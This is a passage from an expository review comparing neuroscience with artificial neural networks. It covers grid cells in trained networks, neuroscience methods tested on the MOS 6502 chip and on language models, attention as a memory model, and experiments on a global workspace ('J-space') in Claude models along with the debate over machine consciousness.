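| Path integration not required | place cells | cells with several scattered fields |
| Path integration required | one grid module | several grid modules |

When there are more units than positions to distinguish, all four combinations produce place cells. A network can therefore share the brain's task and other constraints and still learn a different code, just because it is larger.

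Trained networks support parts of this account. Dorrell and Whittington report that Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2022 critique, and his colleagues later obtained several modules by training a network with a reward of the second kind and further constraints. Other researchers require equal movements to cause equal changes in activity, as in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023). Rewards of this sort can produce hexagonal maps without path integration, but the lattices of different units are then rotated relative to one another, which neuroscientists don't observe within a module. Adding path integration aligns the lattices, so the task does shape the code, but only together with the other constraints.

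### The same map from a different mechanism

A further problem is that ordinary recurrent networks trained to path-integrate can still track position without their grid units. Earlier studies found this, and also found that band-like units seemed to do the path integration. In 2025, Tianhao Chu and colleagues explained why. The networks split the problem into two one-dimensional ones and solve each with a ring attractor, whose units respond in bands. They then build grid units from the band units because the training target rewards grid units.

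In the attractor model of the brain, by contrast, grid cells perform the path integration. A rat's grid cell could therefore be essential to navigation while a network's grid unit with an identical map is a by-product.

*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* cites path integration as a case in which trained networks recover the brain's precise mechanism. A review by the same two authors, Dorrell and Whittington, concludes that brains and standard trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms. The review is the better source because it examines the individual studies. Networks that learn a separate matrix for each movement can't show whether training recovers the brain's mechanism, because they have no units that represent the movement. Dorrell and Whittington know of no model, whether trained on a task or derived from one, that combines hexagonal maps,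 aligned modules of several sizes and the direction-tuned grid cells that the brain appears to use.

### What the match is worth

Rats and trained networks both path-integrate well, but the argument from shared constraints also requires the mechanisms that work to be few and similar. This premise is false for grid cells, because thousands of networks tracked position without them. The presence of grid cells in rats is therefore little reason to expect them in an artificial agent that tracks its position. We can expect such an agent to carry some estimate of its position, since it couldn't do the task otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise think that the variables a task requires are more likely to be shared than the responses of single units.

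The networks that did develop grids add less support than they seem to for a common cause behind grids in networks and brains. If researchers keep adjusting the training target until grids appear, grids are almost certain to appear whether or not the brain has them for the same reason. By Bayes' theorem, finding them then barely changes the odds of a common cause. Such a model still shows that certain conditions are sufficient for grids, and it can still be tested on features that nobody tuned for. The networks trained on surround targets did poorly on two such features, the number of modules and the mechanism. Continuous attractor models did better, predicting that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship across environments and behavioural states, which later recordings confirmed.

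If the added choices correspond to real constraints, the match supports the claim that a system will tend to develop grid modules if it path-integrates with few units, has nonnegative activity and must tell many positions apart. Evidence from outside the grid cell literature supports the condition of nonnegative activity. The reward that levels off is less independent of the grid cell results, because Dorrell and colleagues introduced it after seeing that linear rewards don't lead to the use of several modules.

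Evidence for that theory has since been mixed. The theory predicts small differences in orientation between modules, and recordings, including some reported in 2025, show them. Its natural extension to three dimensions predicts that grid cells' firing fields form regular lattices, but in rats exploring a three-dimensional space, the fields are scattered irregularly.

Researchers could test the conditional claim on networks by fixing every constraint in advance and varying only the number of units. If Dorrell and Whittington are right, networks should develop place cells when they have more than enough units, and grid modules instead when there are more positions than units.

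## Neuroscience's methods and their known failures

Grid cells turned out to be a poor guide to what a navigating network contains. Researchers discovered this with neuroscience's methods, by mapping each unit's activity across an arena and checking whether the network could navigate without its grid units. A method can therefore transfer even when a finding doesn't. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, compares studying brains and networks to studying two species of animal. A useful method should work on both, even if it reveals that they perform the same task in different ways. The network doesn't have to share the brain's mechanism, as long as it meets the method's assumptions.

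Some assumptions of neuroscience's methods are easy to check in neural networks. Principal component analysis needs only a table of activity, which researchers can record from any network. Noise correlations, the tendency of two neurons to vary together when the same picture appears repeatedly, can't be measured in most networks, because these respond identically every time. If a researcher added noise, the correlations would mostly reflect the kind of noise they chose.

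Interpreting a result requires other assumptions. If a function is lost when we silence a unit, we can conclude that the unit performed it only by assuming that everything else kept working as before. Neuroscientists have found that assumptions like this often fail in brains, and many of the reasons also apply to neural networks.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

One way to test a method is to apply it to a machine that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard analyses from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. That circuit is made of logic gates, each built from a few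 transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the analyses would recover this description. They used a simulation in which they could record and alter all 3,510 transistors, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports a lesion experiment that fixed one transistor at a time in the "on" state and checked whether each of three games could still draw its first frame. Lesions to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and lesions to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 were necessary for only one. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and none is specialised for a game, though someone who got the same result from a brain might conclude that some were specific to Donkey Kong.

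Binary addition shows how a general-purpose part can look specialised. In binary, 3 + 4 is 011 + 100, and no column contains two ones, so nothing carries. But 3 + 5 is 011 + 101, which requires a carry from every column. Suppose a fault prevents the adder from carrying. A game that adds 3 and 4 before its first frame will start normally, but one that adds 3 and 5 may not. The faulty part looks specific to the second game, though the games differ only in the numbers they add.

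The other analyses gave results that looked much like those from real brains:

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | several types | there is only one physical type |
| Tuning curves | some transistors are most active at a certain pixel brightness | those transistors are not directly related to brightness |
| Average activity of each region | rhythms that differ between regions | the rhythms are by-products |
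| Granger causality | in Pitfall, the accumulator does not affect the registers | it does affect them |
| Reducing all activity to six components | some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | both signals exist but explain little of the processing |

Granger causality analysis tests whether past values of one signal improve predictions of another. It also got some influences right, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator. Registers are small stores for numbers, and the accumulator is the register that holds the results of arithmetic.

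The simulation recorded everything, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. Jonas and Kording suggest that controlling exactly which instructions the chip was executing would have made the lesions more informative. A theory would also have helped, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

### Is the chip a fair test?

Some neuroscientists thought Jonas and Kording were attacking a straw man. In the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have more redundancy than the chip, respond more variably, are products of evolution and have no software separate from their hardware.

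Jonas and Kording had argued that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it has a single type of transistor, few modules and no randomness. This answers the point about variability well, but the point about software less well. The instructions that distinguish Donkey Kong from Pitfall are in the game's memory, outside the processor, so no lesion to the processor could have found them. But a brain stores what it has learned in its own connections, and a neural network stores it in its weights, so lesions to a network might locate something specific to one skill.

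Lindsay thinks artificial networks are a better testing ground than the chip, partly because their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do. She also thinks it helps that researchers don't know beforehand how a trained network works, because those who know the answer may let it guide them and then credit the method. She suggests choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing every outcome on a four-step scale. From lowest to highest, the analysis shows nothing interpretable, provides an intuition, suggests a specific experiment, or is confirmed by that experiment. For example, an analysis might separate the activity that represents a handwritten digit from the activity that represents noise in the image. If the analysis is right, removing the noise activity should help the network recognise noisy digits.

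Better methods might also have succeeded on the chip. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, disturbed the chip's transistors one by one to find out which ones influenced which. They trained a transformer to recognise these influences from ordinary recordings of one half of the chip, and tested it on the other half. It did significantly better than Granger causality and the other standard methods, so the recordings contained evidence about causes that those methods had missed. But this approach requires many examples with known causes, which are much easier to produce for a network than for a brain. Even a full list of influences would not explain how the chip works. Jonas and Kording had its complete wiring diagram and still needed an engineer's knowledge to interpret it.

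### Information that is present but unused

Neuroscientists often train a classifier to decode something from brain activity, such as whether a person is looking at an animal. If the classifier succeeds with new pictures, the activity contains information about animals. This does not show that the brain uses the information, because the brain may have nothing that reads the activity the way the classifier does.

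One way to investigate use is to compare the classifier with behaviour. A linear classifier divides the space of activity patterns along the boundary w·x + b = 0, and a pattern x lies at a distance of

d = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

from it. If people rely on this information, pictures whose patterns lie close to the boundary should be harder to categorise, so reaction times should be longer when d is small. Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, found that they could decode a picture's category throughout the visual parts of the brain. However, only some of these representations predicted how people categorised the pictures, and the prediction was best near the front of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain.

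A correlation with reaction times is still indirect evidence that the brain uses a representation. In *Using neural distance to predict reaction time for categorizing the animacy, shape*, Ritchie and Op de Beeck (2019) point out that earlier experiments of this kind had not controlled for visual properties such as shape. Animals tend to resemble one another in shape, so a region that represents only shape might predict how fast people recognise animals.

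Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by removing it, as with the direction that predicts brain activity. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, did this with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. To remove information about parts of speech, for example, they trained a linear classifier to identify them from the model's activity, then deleted the directions the classifier used. Other directions could carry the same information, so they trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process until linear classifiers did no better than guessing.

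Deleting hundreds of directions could harm any model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. They found that a property could be easy to decode without being important for predicting words. Deleting part-of-speech information did serious damage, but deleting information about phrase boundaries, which a classifier could read well, made hardly any difference. However, the method leaves behind anything that only a nonlinear classifier could read, and it also deletes whatever is correlated with the property.

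### Selective units and important units

A unit that responds strongly to cats seems likely to matter for recognising cats. One common measure of selectivity compares a unit's average activation for its preferred class, m, with its average for all other classes, r:

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)

A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8, while one that averages 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.11. But the formula leaves out the unit's weights to the next layer. If those weights are near zero for the first unit and large for the second, silencing the second will do more damage.

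In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues silenced units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. Two years later, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity directly by adding a term to the training loss. Discouraging selectivity raised the accuracy of one network by about 2 percentage points, and encouraging it lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

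But overall accuracy can hide what a selective unit does. If a network sorts equal numbers of photographs into 1,000 classes, and silencing one unit lowers accuracy on only one class by 30 points, average accuracy falls by just 0.03 points. Bolei Zhou and colleagues reported in 2018 that silencing selective units could badly reduce accuracy on a few classes while hardly affecting overall accuracy. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing the activity of interpretable units altered a model's behaviour as expected. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable guide to which classes a researcher should check after silencing a unit, even if it poorly predicts the unit's overall importance.

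In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues found that they could still decode the variables of a monkey's task from its prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them. Suppose v is 1 or −1 depending on which picture the monkey has to remember, and n is a large quantity that varies for other reasons. One neuron fires at a rate of 20 + n + v and another at 20 + n. Neither rate alone reveals much about v, but subtracting the second from the first gives v exactly. Someone who studied the neurons one at a time would probably ignore both. Being able to decode the variables from unselective neurons doesn't prove that the monkey uses those neurons.

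### Damage affects the undamaged parts

Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately and severely disrupts its song. If neuroscientists destroy the region permanently, the song worsens at first but then recovers. Timothy Otchy and colleagues reported this in 2015 and explained that suddenly silencing the region also disrupts other circuits that receive input from it. After permanent damage, those circuits have time to adjust. Temporary silencing alone would have suggested that the finch can't sing without the region. A more familiar problem with lesions is the opposite, that other parts of the brain take over and make the damaged part look less important than it was.

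A network whose weights are fixed after training can't recover over several days as the finch does, but it can partly make up for damage while processing a single prompt. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed individual attention heads from language models and found that later components often reduced the effect of the removal, which is called self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from prompt to prompt and sometimes more than made up for the original loss.

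Part of this self-repair happens because a transformer rescales its activity to a standard size before choosing the next word. Suppose the activity has a length of 6 in the direction that favours the correct word and 8 in a perpendicular direction. Its total size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the score for the correct word is 6/10 = 0.60. If one head supplied 3 of the 6, removing it leaves 3 and 8. The total size is then about 8.5, and the score is 3/8.5, or about 0.35. The head had contributed 0.30 to the score, but removing it lowered the score by only 0.25. The smaller divisor offset about a sixth of the damage, without any component detecting the loss.

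Researchers can measure the head's direct contribution by holding the divisor and all later components at their original values, which would be impossible in a finch. But setting a head's output to zero can repeat the mistake of the temporary finch experiment, since later layers may fail because they receive activity that never occurs in normal use. Researchers often replace the output with its average instead, or with the head's output on another prompt. Hu and colleagues note that the results of such replacements can vary with the procedure and the measure of success.

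### Looking for a language network

Brain areas differ in position from person to person, so neuroscientists often find them with a functional localiser, a short test that identifies an area by its responses. To find the language network, they scan people while they read sentences and strings of invented words, then select the voxels that respond more to the sentences.

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) applied this test to 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network*. For each unit, they compared its average activation for sentences, s, with its average for strings of invented words, u, using

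t = (s − u) / √(σₛ²/Nₛ + σᵤ²/Nᵤ)

where σ² is the variance of the unit's activation and N the number of items of each kind. They called the 1 percent of units with the highest values the model's language network. Silencing these units severely impaired performance on language tests, and silencing an equal number of random units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than random units did. Similar tests for reasoning and for understanding other people's beliefs found specialised units in some models but not in others.

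Every network has a top 1 percent of units, even a network with no specialisation, so the important evidence is the effect of silencing those units. Silencing random units is a useful control, but they may differ from the selected ones in other ways, such as their activity or the size of their outgoing weights. Silencing units matched on these properties would be a stricter comparison. The sentences and invented words may also differ in ways that affect a model more than a person. A language model splits text into pieces, and invented words usually break into more and rarer pieces than real ones. A unit could therefore pass the test by responding to familiar pieces of text, regardless of what the sentence means.

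In people, the name "language network" also implies that other abilities can survive without it. Some patients with severe damage to the network have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic. The equivalent in a model would be losing grammar but keeping arithmetic after its language network is disabled. This is awkward to test because the model reads problems and answers them in text, though using problems written only in digits and symbols would help. Without such evidence, a model's "language network" is only a group of units that respond more strongly to sentences than to invented words and whose loss impairs language. Finding such a group tells us something about the model, but it doesn't justify applying other findings about the human language network to it.

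### Principles for inferring mechanisms

Hu and colleagues propose six principles for avoiding errors like these, numbered from zero:

| | Principle | A mistake it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every inference depends on how one measures | mistaking an artefact of the method for a mechanism |
| 1 | Treat the level of explanation as a hypothesis | assuming that single units are the right parts to study |
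| 2 | Distinguish information present from information used | relying on decoding alone |
| 3 | Distinguish causal relevance from causal role | announcing a "Donkey Kong transistor" |
| 4 | Distinguish the roles of parts from their organisation | listing parts without saying how they depend on one another |
| 5 | Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the level | basing a general explanation on the details of one network |

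They illustrate the fourth principle with an experiment on mice by Nuo Li and colleagues. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in a planning area on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the end of the wait. Together, these results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side at a time might have suggested that neither was needed. Researchers who study networks can run a similar test by removing two attention heads separately and then together.

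Two earlier frameworks also draw on neuroscience, and both use Marr's three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) sorts neuroscience's methods by the level they address. To study deception by a language model, for example, researchers would ask at the computational level what counts as lying and what function it serves in the model's behaviour. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and at the implementation level, which heads and units are involved. He, Achterberg and colleagues think interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level.

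Martina Vilas and colleagues published their framework in the same year. Zhonghao He and colleagues say that it focuses more on the overall scientific approach, while their own focuses more on particular methods and findings. Vilas and colleagues emphasise that the levels constrain one another. Knowing the task narrows down the possible algorithms, and knowing the physical parts rules out algorithms that those parts couldn't carry out.

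He and colleagues' advice is most useful for choosing a method, and Hu and colleagues' for judging what its results establish. They differ somewhat on where to begin. He and colleagues want to start with the task, as Marr recommended starting with aerodynamics to understand how birds fly. This would have worked well for the microprocessor, because someone who knew it did arithmetic would have looked for an adder. Starting with the task is harder for a language model, because "predict the next piece of text" gives little idea of what any particular circuit is for, so there it seems wiser to follow Hu and colleagues' advice and leave the level of explanation open.

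The evidence for all these frameworks is mainly argument and selected examples. Researchers could test them directly with Tracr, a 2023 program that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights, so that the correct explanation is known in advance. Two groups could study the same transformers, with only one group following the principles. Lindsay's worry about known answers would still apply, because a test built from short programs favours methods that find simple mechanisms.

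### When every weight is available

Some of neuroscience's difficulties don't arise in neural networks. A neuroscientist who gets an unexpected result can always suspect an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's alertness. Lindsay notes that researchers studying a network can't blame such factors because they can record and change everything, so a failure to explain the network points to a weakness in their methods.

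Even a complete record of a system does not by itself explain what the system does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that a whole language model could in principle be written out as one enormous mathematical function, but that this alone would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. *Understanding Large Language Models* says that researchers know the hardware and the sequence of matrix multiplications but still fail to predict many of the model's abilities from its design and training.

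Full access also doesn't guarantee that there is only one good explanation. According to Barez and colleagues, the circuits that researchers extract may capture only part of a model's computation, and it can be hard to establish that a circuit is sufficient or that no other would do as well. Suppose units A and B both output 1 when a noun is plural, and a later unit becomes active if A + B is at least 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the behaviour. Someone who silenced A and B one at a time would see no change and could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Silencing both together would show that the later unit depends on them, but a large network has far too many combinations of units to test them all.

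## Theories of memory and the global workspace in language models

Neuroscientists also have theories about how the many parts of the brain work together, for example when a person retrieves a memory or becomes aware of a sound. Each theory makes several claims, and some can hold in a neural network while others fail, so researchers have to check each claim separately.

### Attention and the hippocampus

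An attention head retrieves information in much the same way as a well-known model of memory. At the current position in a text, the head computes a query q, and every position i up to that point has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head compares the query with each key and outputs an average of the values, weighted by

aᵢ = exp(βq·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βq·kⱼ)

where β sets how strongly the head favours the best match.

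In the memory model, connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. Storing a memory v with a cue k adds the product vkᵀ to a table of connection strengths, M. A new cue q then retrieves

Mq = Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ

This is attention without the exponential or the requirement that the weights add up to one. Suppose q is (1, 0) and the two stored keys are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The memory model returns the first memory plus 0.6 times the second. Attention with β = 10 gives the two memories weights of 0.98 and 0.02.

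In 2022, James Whittington and colleagues linked transformers to a detailed model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex in which memories combine what an animal senses with where it is. In their transformer version, the queries and keys represent places and the values represent what the animal senses there. After training, some units resembled place cells and grid cells. But the researchers had replaced the transformer's usual position labels with a position code that the network learned to update from the animal's movements. A language model receives no such movements, so the result is no reason to expect grid cells in one.

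The equations connect the transformer to a model of the hippocampus, and that model may be wrong. If it is right, whatever follows from the shared equations should hold for both the brain and the transformer. For example, memories with similar cues should be easier to confuse. If the product of the query and the second key were 0.95 instead of 0.6, attention would give the two memories weights of 0.62 and 0.38. The hippocampus also seems to replay experiences during sleep, but the equations don't cover sleep, so they don't help transfer findings about replay to transformers.

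### Induction heads and free recall

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "river, lamp, spoon" and later "river" again, the head attends to "lamp" and makes the model more likely to write "lamp" next. These heads help language models learn from examples in a prompt.

An induction head relies on an earlier head to find the word that followed the current word last time, such as "lamp" after "river". The two heads can do this in different ways. The earlier head may label each word with the word before it, so that the induction head only has to match the label "after river". Or the earlier head may find where "river" last occurred, and the induction head then attends to the next word.

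In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it on the list, more often one that followed it than one that preceded it. The context maintenance and retrieval model explains both tendencies with a mental context that changes gradually during the list. In a simplified version, the context after word t is

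cₜ = 0.8cₜ₋₁ + 0.6xₜ

where xₜ is the word's own contribution. Neighbouring words have similar contexts, so bringing back one word's context helps to retrieve its neighbours. The word's contribution also remains in later contexts, with weights of 0.48, 0.38 and so on, but it is absent from earlier ones. This favours the words that followed.

In 2024, Li Ji-An and colleagues gave language models repeated sequences of random words. They measured how much each attention head attended to words at various distances from the earlier occurrence of the current word, and fitted a model of human recall to the resulting curves. Some heads, often in the middle and later layers, favoured words near the earlier occurrence, especially those after it, as people do when recalling a list. Disabling these heads impaired learning from the prompt more than disabling random heads did.

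The fit covers only the curve for distance. People also recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and a head could have the right distance curve without showing this. The recall model is also flexible enough to produce, with suitable settings, the single sharp peak of an ideal induction head, which people's recall doesn't have.

Ji-An and colleagues also argue that the mechanisms are similar. The recall model retrieves a word's earlier context and uses it to find the next word, much as an induction head can use the place where "river" last occurred. However, researchers have mostly described induction heads in trained models as using labels.

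### Equations, behaviour and mechanism

When two systems obey the same equation, that justifies carrying over only what follows from the equation. For example, a pendulum and an electrical circuit can obey the same equation, and an engineer can use it to predict how either will oscillate. But the pendulum's string is no reason to think the circuit has one.

Similar behaviour justifies less, because different mechanisms can produce it, as with the clockwork and digital clocks.

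Two mechanisms are similar only if changing a part of one has the same kind of effect as changing the corresponding part of the other. A researcher could test this in an induction head by altering the position that the earlier head passes on. If the induction head then attended to a different word, its mechanism would resemble the recall model. If it still attended to "lamp", it would probably be using labels.

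### Global workspace theory

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the brain activity that controls breathing, which people can't observe in themselves, with an image that comes to mind, which they can describe and think about. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is an account of this difference. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons.

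In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) set out the main claims of global workspace theory. Specialised processors for vision, language and movement work in parallel, without awareness. A workspace selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them, so that a person can talk about it, remember it or use it in a new task. The workspace has limited capacity, so contents compete for access. This is why people concentrating on one thing can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

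On this theory, entry to the workspace is all or nothing. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, brain activity either dies away or amplifies itself and spreads widely, which neuroscientists call ignition. The same stimulus can produce either result if it is right at the threshold.

### Finding the J-space

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because people can usually report what they are conscious of, they searched for activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

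At each position in a text, a transformer passes a vector of activity, h, from layer to layer. A small change to this vector affects the final layer at the same position and at later ones. For each layer ℓ, the researchers averaged this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), with t′ ≥ t

Here t is the position of the change and t′ is the position of its effect. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, combines J(ℓ) with the weights that turn final activity into scores for tokens (words or parts of words). This gives one direction for every token.

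The averaging separates what an activity pattern represents from how the model uses it in a particular text. For example, a small increase along some direction might raise the score of "spider" by 0.2 in each of two texts. It might also raise the score of "yes" by 0.4 in one text and lower it by 0.4 in the other, because the texts contain opposite questions. The averages would be 0.2 for "spider" and 0 for "yes", so the lens would link the direction with spiders.

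The J-space is the set of all activity patterns one can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in a layer's activity.

### Swapping one concept for another

The J-space is by design related to what the model says, but it could still have had no role in silent reasoning. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping made the answer for the swapped-in concept the most likely one in 70 percent of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

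A further experiment tested whether any representation of the concept would have worked as well. The researchers estimated each unspoken concept's representation without the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically explained only 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part did so in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the concept's J-space activity fixed. This is good evidence that the J-space matters much more to these answers than its small share of the variance would suggest.

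The evidence that many processes can use the same representation is more mixed. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 when the swaps were made at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weakly active in the lens. The model may, for example, do simple arithmetic outside the J-space or represent small numbers in directions that the lens misses.

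The theory also implies that routine processing should not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The same pattern appeared across eight passages.

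When the researchers instead removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, performance on multi-step questions fell to near zero in the most severe version, while sentiment classification hardly changed. This result alone could mean that any damage affects harder tasks first. The Spanish experiment is less open to that objection because the model gave sensible answers about the wrong language rather than just getting worse.

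### Structural signatures

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space is built like a workspace. It carried lasting, abstract content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers the lens showed little of interest, and in later layers the J-space's contents mostly matched the next token.

To measure capacity, researchers had the model read long lists of unrelated words. At any point, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens across all layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. When the list contained only animals, almost all of it appeared within the first few items, including animals the model hadn't yet read. The model seems to represent the category here, so counting active words would greatly overstate how many separate ideas it represents.

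To test for broadcast, the researchers examined the model's weights. Later layers amplified J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small group of attention heads specialised in copying J-space contents to other positions. In one test, the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Disabling the specialised heads reduced correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling random heads did not.

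To test for ignition, they blended the input vectors for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In early layers, activity varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a depth of about 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them, even when they measured it without the lens.

An abrupt switch is weaker evidence for ignition than it may seem. If α is the first country's share of the blend, a single unit with the output

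1 / (1 + exp(−20(α − 0.5)))

gives 0.12 when α is 0.4 and 0.88 when α is 0.6. It involves no competition for limited space and no activity that sustains itself. Tests that overload the workspace are more informative. The model could hold two simple concepts at once, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache describe this interference as moderate and say it is unclear whether the limits resemble those in people.

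### How much of the theory matches

| Claim about the brain | Finding in the language model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People can report workspace contents | swaps in the J-space change reports | matched, but reportability defined the J-space |
| Flexible reasoning needs the workspace and routine processing does not | swaps change inferences but not fluent continuation | matched in the tasks tested |
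| All processors receive the contents | many circuits read them, but many swaps fail | partly matched |
| Capacity is very limited | a few unrelated ideas at a time | partly matched |
| Contents compete for all-or-nothing entry | abrupt switching and some interference | partly matched |
| Specialised modules work in parallel | no clear modules shown | unknown |
| Present contents help select the next ones | earlier reasoning steps shape later ones, but how contents enter is unclear | unknown |
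| Neurons with long-range connections form the workspace | the same units also carry other information | unmatched |
| Recurrent loops sustain the contents | one pass through the layers for each token | unmatched |

How much a mismatch between brains and transformers matters depends on the finding being transferred. Neuroscientists have identified signs of consciousness in the resting brain's spontaneous activity, which anaesthesia disrupts. A transformer has no activity between inputs, so those findings don't apply to it. The lack of recurrent loops matters less for a chain of three reasoning steps, because successive layers can carry out steps that a brain would carry out over time. For longer reasoning, the model can write down intermediate results and read them back.

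The human workspace also has to maintain information that would otherwise fade. A transformer's attention can retrieve earlier activity directly, so Gurnee and colleagues expect its workspace contents to change more abruptly from one token to the next. This is a reason not to apply findings about how quickly people lose a thought to transformers.

Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for both report and reasoning, and they consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that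 the stream coordinates specialised modules, as global workspace theory requires. They find signs of a stream but no conclusive evidence for one. They point out that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on future words, which could partly explain why those directions influence so many circuits.

In the same collection, Neel Nanda reports that he and two colleagues replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. He is convinced that language models keep intermediate results in some shared space, but he has no firm view on whether it resembles a global workspace. He had partly expected such a space for reasons unrelated to the brain. If many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, a single standard direction for it saves each circuit from learning several.

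The constraint in Nanda's explanation may also apply to brains, since they too have to pass results between many processes. The explanation would be a reason to expect a common format in other networks that reuse intermediate results, but not to expect ignition or a limit of one thought at a time. Human-written text could also have shaped the format. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space consists of words because the model can act only by producing them, and they predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part.

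Researchers have also begun to test another prediction of the theory. In one form of conditioning, a person learns that one stimulus signals another, and this learning seems to require awareness if the two are separated by a second or two. At the suggestion of Dehaene and Naccache, Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team devised an equivalent for Claude, in which the first word of a sequence, such as "violin", determines the last, such as "river". Preliminary results indicate that removing J-space activity impairs Claude's prediction of the last word when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent. A useful check would be whether longer gaps make the task more vulnerable to any damage, not just to the removal of J-space activity.

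### From access to experience

Suppose later work filled every gap in the table. An argument that the model has conscious experience would still need another premise:

1. Anything with a global workspace has conscious experience.
2. The model has a global workspace.
3. Therefore, the model has conscious experience.

The experiments bear only on the second premise, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the first. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Finding a workspace is evidence of access consciousness. In Hesse's table for analogies, the first premise is a vertical relation, and researchers dispute it even for humans, the source of the analogy.

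Dehaene and Naccache are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. In their view, being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace, so a machine could in principle be conscious if it also monitored itself. They suspect that people who ask for more are assuming a mysterious ingredient that only biological brains have. But they urge caution about Claude, which has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations, and probably no sense of being the same self over time.

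Critics can accept every experimental result and still reject the first premise. Some might reverse the argument and say the theory must be false as an account of experience, since the model has a workspace and obviously feels nothing. Dehaene and Naccache anticipate this objection. The experiments can't settle the dispute, because the two sides start from opposite views about whether the model feels anything.

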